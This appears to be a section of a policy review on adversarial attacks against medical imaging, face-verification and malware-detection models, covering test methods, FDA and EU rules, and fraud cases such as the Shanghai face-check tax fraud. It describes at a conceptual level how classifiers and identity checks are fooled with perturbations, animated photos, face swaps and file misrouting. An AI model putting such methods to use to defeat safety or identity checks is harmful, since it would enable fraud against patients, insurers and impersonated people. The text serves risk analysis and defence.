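An attack's budget and its visibility need to be measured separately. Across budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, Curl and colleagues found almost no correlation between an attack's success and either the size of the change (0.01 for transformers) or a standard measure of image similarity (0.05). They conclude that the success rate alone is a poor measure of risk. That seems right, but the correlations are low partly because white-box attacks on the transformers succeeded at least 99.5% of the time on every dataset, so a larger budget could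 hardly make them more successful.

An image similarity formula also can't substitute for a doctor's judgement. A better test would give radiologists a mix of attacked and ordinary scans, without saying which are which, and ask for a diagnosis. It would measure how often they overrule the model when an attack has made its output wrong.

### What US regulators ask for

The main US text is *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, issued in its current form on 3 February. Its recommendations are not binding, although US law requires makers of "cyber devices" to have processes that give reasonable assurance of security. The FDA recommends several kinds of security test, and wants manufacturers to report who did the testing, how independent the testers were of the designers, how long they spent and what they found. It also recommends repeating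 tests after release at intervals that suit the risk, for example every year. Yearly tests would be too infrequent for a malware detector, whose performance can fall sharply within months.

A second text, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), deals with AI directly but is still a draft. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is one of the agency's priorities for the coming 12 months.

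The FDA's draft lists "model evasion", in which an attacker alters an input so that the model misclassifies it, among the risks. But the minimum tests it proposes are fuzz testing and penetration testing. Fuzz testing feeds a program malformed inputs to see whether it fails. An adversarial scan is a valid image, and random changes of the same size as the attacker's rarely fool a model, so a device could pass a fuzz test with no defence against adversarial examples. Penetration testers try to break into the system, and they attack the model only if the manufacturer asks them to.

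The FDA's draft is stronger on statistics, recommending that manufacturers justify the size of their clinical test sample, keep the test data from the developers and analyse results by age, sex, race, disease, site and equipment. The FDA expects enough patients for a statistically reliable result in a subgroup only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that subgroup. Otherwise it asks only for an effort to include "reasonable numbers". These recommendations concern ordinary performance, and the draft does not extend them to attacked inputs.

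FDA staff may already ask for more than the draft specifies. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a dramatic increase in security questions about AI devices, even those whose only connection is a USB port. Its examples are about poisoning and access to data rather than altered inputs.

Public records show little about what manufacturers have tested. In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) read the summaries that the FDA publishes for authorised devices. For more than 65% of the devices, the summary either didn't describe how the manufacturer had assessed security risks or described a method the researchers considered inadequate. This doesn't prove that most devices went untested, because a summary may leave out tests that the manufacturer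 ran, and the researchers were proposing their own method as an improvement. They also found that newer summaries mention security more often.

### The EU's law and NIST's taxonomy

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (2024), which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address "where appropriate", but leaves the methods of measurement to later work.

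The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as identifying people remotely by their faces, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. The change took effect on 27 July, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The 2024 Act placed many medical devices in the second group. It does not list one-to-one face verification, such as phone unlocking, as high-risk, and most malware detectors probably fall outside the high-risk rules too.

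NIST's taxonomy, by contrast, is voluntary and sets no standard that a product can pass or fail. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, which helps testers state a threat model clearly. It also recommends testing with adaptive attacks.

None of these texts sets a minimum robust accuracy or a minimum number of attacked cases. The FDA's draft comes closest to dealing with small datasets by asking for a justified sample size, but it offers no way to compensate for having too few patients.

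A numerical threshold on its own would do little good. Thermometer encoding would have met a requirement of 75% robust accuracy at 8/255 if its developers had chosen the attack. Regulators could instead require a claim that others can check, such as "no failures on 300 patients from three hospitals, at 2/255, under white-box attacks by an independent team that knew the defence". A hospital with only 50 suitable patients could make the same kind of claim, with an upper bound of 6% on the failure rate.

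## Who would carry out such attacks, and what harm could follow?

Criminals already defraud health insurers and evade face checks and malware scanners for money, but there is little evidence that they use computed perturbations to do it. They usually have easier methods. The best-documented fraud against a face check relied on animated photographs, and none of the sources cited here reports an adversarial attack on a medical system in use. Perturbations could become more attractive as defenders block the easier methods. Some of the harm, especially to patients, would be hard to notice and impossible to undo.

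### Money that depends on a diagnosis

American insurers process billions of medical claims a year, and their decisions direct trillions of dollars, as Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues point out in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a 2019 policy article in *Science*. Hospitals and doctors want the largest payments they can get, and insurers want to pay as little as possible. The article puts medical fraud at $250 billion.

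Most existing manipulation of medical claims needs no machine learning. Some clinics bill for a more expensive service than they provided (upcoding), and some doctors exaggerate how long a patient was under anaesthesia. Other cases are harder to judge, because every code on a claim can be true even though the doctor chose the codes to get the claim approved. For example, the Endocrine Society advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse the claim, and to bill instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure.

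Finlayson and colleagues describe how a dishonest clinic could come to use adversarial examples against an insurer. The insurer might pay for the removal of a mole only if a classifier finds the mole suspicious. The clinic would probably start by sending a picture of another patient's mole. If the insurer then began checking that each picture came from the right patient, the clinic would have a reason to add faint noise to a genuine picture instead.

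They also imagine a drug company that adds noise to post-treatment scans in a trial where software measures the result. A third example is a doctor who words a patient's record so that a model approves an opioid prescription. In their illustration, changing "back pain" to "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" to "alcohol dependence" turns a high risk score into a low one.

All three examples are hypothetical. In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found advanced adversarial attacks in health care, and none of the later work cited here reports one.

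But an attack of this kind could go unnoticed because specialists often disagree about the correct diagnosis. A clinic might photograph 100 borderline moles a year, about half of which specialists would call malignant. If it altered enough pictures for the classifier to call 80 malignant, a reviewer checking any of the 30 extra cases would find a diagnosis that a reasonable specialist might have made. Only the clinic's total would look odd, so an insurer would have to compare clinics to find the fraud.

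### When the model was wrong first

Slee (2019) objects in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, a reply to the *Science* article, that some of these doctors might be correcting the model's errors rather than causing them. A workaround is the opposite of an adversarial attack because it changes an input that the model would have got wrong so that the model gives the right answer. A doctor who rewords a record to get a painkiller for a patient could be doing either, and nobody can tell which without knowing the right answer.

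Slee therefore opposes the proposal by Finlayson and colleagues to store a hash of each image. He argues that it would leave doctors less room for judgement, and that it treats a dispute over money as a security problem with the doctor as the suspect. Insurers can exploit the system too. Slee quotes an earlier suggestion that some of them routinely refuse treatments they ought to cover, knowing that doctors won't have time to appeal every refusal.

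The objection is convincing for billing codes and wording, where a doctor chooses among true descriptions. It is weaker for computed noise, because a doctor who adds it gives the insurer false evidence even if the diagnosis is right. A hash wouldn't prevent most workarounds, since a doctor could still choose different codes or photograph the mole again from another angle. But Slee is right that a rule against manipulation doesn't help a patient whom the model has wrongly refused. A quick appeal to a human reviewer would let honest doctors disagree openly.

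### The Shanghai tax fraud

People have attacked identity checks in practice. The case security researchers cite most prominently is a fraud against a Chinese tax authority. MITRE (2023), a US non-profit that runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes it as an "adversarial attack" on a facial recognition system, with losses of over $77 million. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities that lists the ATLAS case under "Adversarial Example", two people fraudulently collected the $77 million.

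Press reports of the case don't support the label or the loss attributed to it. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, the group bought high-definition photographs and personal data on the black market. They used an app to make the faces appear to nod, blink and open their mouths, and the system received this video instead of a live picture from the phone's camera. Their shell company could then issue fake tax invoices. In January 2021 Shanghai prosecutors announced the prosecution of two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had operated since 2018.

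None of these accounts mentions a computed perturbation. The recogniser seems to have matched the faces to the right identities, but the system failed to detect that no live person was in front of the camera. That makes the fraud an injection attack. It counts as an adversarial example only under a broad definition, such as the one in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which covers any input an attacker designs to make a model err.

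The 500 million yuan ($76.2 million) was the value of the fake invoices, not what the pair earned. Someone who buys a fake invoice can use it to claim back tax on a purchase that never happened. At a tax rate of 13%, for example, invoices worth 500 million yuan would support claims for about 65 million yuan. The reports give neither the pair's income nor the state's loss. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* described the invoice value as money the pair had allegedly netted, and the same mistake later appeared in AVID.

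Yuan (2021), in *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件* ("Hongkou prosecutors report a new type of personal-data crime"), describes what appears to be the same case. Prosecutors came across the face fraud through a very large invoice fraud. The people involved had used the same method to help others get past checks in apps for government services, security, payments and shopping, and were eventually convicted of misusing personal data. A medical attack might also come to light through an audit of suspicious payments, long before anyone examined the images.

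BTW Media's *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users* reports other convictions in Guangzhou, where people were sentenced to prison for illegally selling personal data and enabling customers to make fake face-verification videos. In a newer ATLAS case, which Mitchell (2025) describes in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, a team at the biometrics company iProov used face-swap video to pass a remote identity check, but only in a test environment. Because ATLAS includes both crimes and demonstrations, the number of entries is a poor guide to how often criminals attack AI systems.

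### Cheaper than computing a perturbation

Gilmer and colleagues argue that much research on defences assumes an unrealistic attacker, who receives an input and may change it only slightly. Real attackers can often choose their own input or change it as much as they like. For example, people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match have to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. They crop the picture or film a television screen, and they have no reason to hide these changes because their viewers don't mind them.

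Criminals who attack face checks can buy what they need cheaply. Yan, Yan and Chen (2020), in *谁在出卖我们的人脸信息？* ("Who is selling our face data?"), found a seller offering 20,000 sets of photographs of people holding their identity cards, at half a yuan each. Other sellers offered software to animate such pictures. Online services that defeat face checks charge 30 to 250 yuan, or about $5 to $38, according to Biometric Update's article on the tax fraud.

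Live face swaps are also cheap. Biometric Update's *Biometric defenses put to the test with faster AI face-swap model* cites an estimate by the company Proof that one costs about 30 cents a minute to run on a consumer laptop. In one case, a swap combined with a stolen identity passed the document checks and led to the transfer of a property valued at $75,000. The security company Group-IB counted roughly 33 injection attempts a day against one financial institution, but this count doesn't show how many succeeded. These figures come from companies with an interest in selling protection.

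Ordinary hacking can be even more profitable. Chen (2023) reports in *Chinese Police Crack Country's First Case of Issuing Fake Invoices Through Hacking* that a gang broke into a computer system, inflated a company's recorded oil stocks and issued false tax invoices. The case involved over 100 billion yuan, 200 times the value of the invoices in the Shanghai fraud, and Chen mentions no face check.

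Researchers had partly overlooked these simpler methods. The Shanghai group exploited the verification procedure around the face recognition models. According to *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (2023), earlier studies of checks split between a phone and a server examined whether the models resist adversarial attacks, but paid too little attention to that procedure.

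*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting break-ins to computer networks, cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to avoid detection. The paper describes simple changes, made without any knowledge of the model, as the most practical attack.

But attackers can exploit a learned detector's weaknesses without computing a gradient. In Android experiments by McFadden and colleagues, an attacker that added harmless code at random hid 59.4% of the malware. Malware authors already produce many variants by encrypting their programs or rewriting the code. If attackers have easier methods, a face check needs better protection against false video before it needs a more robust recogniser, but a malware detector still needs to withstand changes to its input, however the attacker finds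 them.

### When the computed attack was easier

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge the argument that adversarial attacks are rarely the easiest way for criminals to achieve their goals, but they present Gmail as an exception. An attacker would normally have to rework a malicious PDF to hide what it does from a scanner designed for PDFs, which takes time and skill. Their attack changed only a few bytes of the file so that Gmail sent it to the wrong scanner.

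They also point out that writing malware and fooling a classifier often take different skills, so they tested an attacker who disguises finished malware. If criminals divided the work this way, a specialist could charge to disguise other people's malware, much as others already sell ways to get past face checks.

Nasr and colleagues did not measure how long the usual kind of disguise would have taken, so the experiment doesn't show that the whole attack was easier than the alternatives. Their attack also needed the published parameters and a way past Gmail's simpler checks.

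A computed attack is most likely to be the easiest option when the model is the weakest part of a system and the attacker can study a copy of it. Nasr and colleagues recommend making the model strong enough that it is no longer the weakest part, even if it can't resist every attack. If a hospital model is built on a public backbone, attackers can study that backbone. But the model is not the weakest part if a clinic could more easily submit a false claim or another patient's scan. Where nobody checks for those, the clinic would have no need to add adversarial noise to a scan.

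### Who bears the error

The harm depends on who bears the error, how soon anyone notices and whether anyone can put it right. The table compares typical cases.

| Successful attack | Has it happened? | Who bears the error | When someone might notice | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered scan wins a payment | Hypothetical, though billing fraud is common | Insurer, and any patient treated unnecessarily | Perhaps never, if the case was borderline | The money, but not the surgery |
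| Altered scan hides a disease | Hypothetical | Patient | At the next scan, or when symptoms appear | Often not |
| Altered scans help a drug win approval | Hypothetical | Future patients | Possibly years later | The approval, but not the lost time |
| Impostor passes a face check | Yes, with animated photos and face swaps | The person impersonated, and the bank or authority | When a bill or statement arrives | Usually the account, but not the leak of the face |
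| Malware passes a scanner | Yes, with ordinary disguises | Whoever opens the file, and often their employer | Within minutes for ransomware, months for spyware | Files with a backup, but not stolen data |

A patient whose tumour is missed bears the harm personally, whereas banks and insurers can spread a loss over many customers. The person harmed may also have had no say in how the system was built or defended.

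A stolen face causes a different lasting problem, because people can't change their faces after a leak as they would a password (Procuratorate Daily, 2026). The same article reports that online photo services, supervised by prosecutors in Shanghai, deleted more than 600,000 marathon pictures containing runners' face data. Deletion doesn't remove copies that somebody has already saved, but a bank can make those copies much less useful by improving its check that a live person is present, which protects all its customers at once.

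The earlier break-even calculation for cancer screening counted every missed cancer equally. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, allow an error caused by an attack to cost more than an ordinary one. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *p* the share of inputs that attackers alter. If *c*ₐ is the cost of an error caused by an attack and *c*ₙ the cost of an ordinary error, their model implies that robustness is worthwhile when

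$$\frac{c_a}{c_n} > \frac{(1-p)\,z}{p\,(A-z)}.$$

This leaves out the cost of training. It also favours the robust model by assuming that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model and none succeeds against the robust one.

Suppose making a model robust would lower its accuracy from 95% to 93%. If attackers alter one input in 100, robustness is worthwhile when an adversarial error does at least 2.1 times as much harm as an ordinary one. If they alter only one input in 10,000, an adversarial error has to do at least 215 times as much harm.

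Such a large ratio is possible in finance. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan approved by mistake. An ordinary borrower may return the money, or a court can order repayment, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. In medicine, a missed tumour harms the patient about equally whether an attack or an ordinary mistake caused it, so rare attacks are unlikely to justify a less accurate screening model. Insurance payments are closer to the loan example, because a clinic that finds a working method can reuse it.

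Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should change the system around the model instead of making the model robust. The Shanghai case fits this conclusion, since a trustworthy camera feed would have helped more than adversarial training.

### What scarcity adds

Having few labels doesn't give anyone a new motive, but it can make an attack harder to notice and slower to repair.

Small developers are likely to have trouble finding the staff and computing power to build robust models. Raff and colleagues cite a survey in which only 6 of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to this work. They also estimate that robust training can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. A start-up with 800 annotated scans would probably find this harder than most of the surveyed companies would. Google had engineers who could work with researchers and replace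 Gmail's defence. A small developer may attract fewer attackers, though, because less money depends on its model.

Diagnoses of rare diseases often get no second check. If software misses a common cancer, another radiologist may catch it, or a second program trained on different scans may disagree. For a rare disease, there may be only a few specialists in the country, and a hospital may have bought the software because it doesn't employ one. An error, whether or not an attacker caused it, then reaches the patient without anyone catching it.

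A drug trial with few patients is also easier to manipulate. If 20 patients are treated, altering two scans can change the response rate by ten percentage points, while the same change in a trial with 1,000 treated patients would take 100 altered scans. But doctors in a small trial have time to look closely at every scan.

Hospital software is already slow to repair, and repairs take even longer when the hospital has to wait for new data. If one scan in 5,000 shows a certain disease, a hospital that takes 10,000 scans a year sees two cases. It could retrain the model on attacked versions of its old scans, but collecting 50 new cases for an independent test would take 25 years. Fifty such hospitals working together could collect them in six months. Until the repair is tested, the hospital has to rely on it anyway, find a specialist to check the results, or turn the software off.

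Finlayson and colleagues ask whether health care should act before attacks appear. Acting early could prevent them, but it could also commit hospitals to rules designed for the wrong threat. Slee objects that waiting makes the software look cheaper than it is, because hospitals will have to pay for supervision later. The scarcity of labelled data strengthens the case for acting early where repairing a model would take years, at least with measures that need no labels. For example, hospitals could use signed images and arrange in advance for a specialist at another hospital to check doubtful cases.
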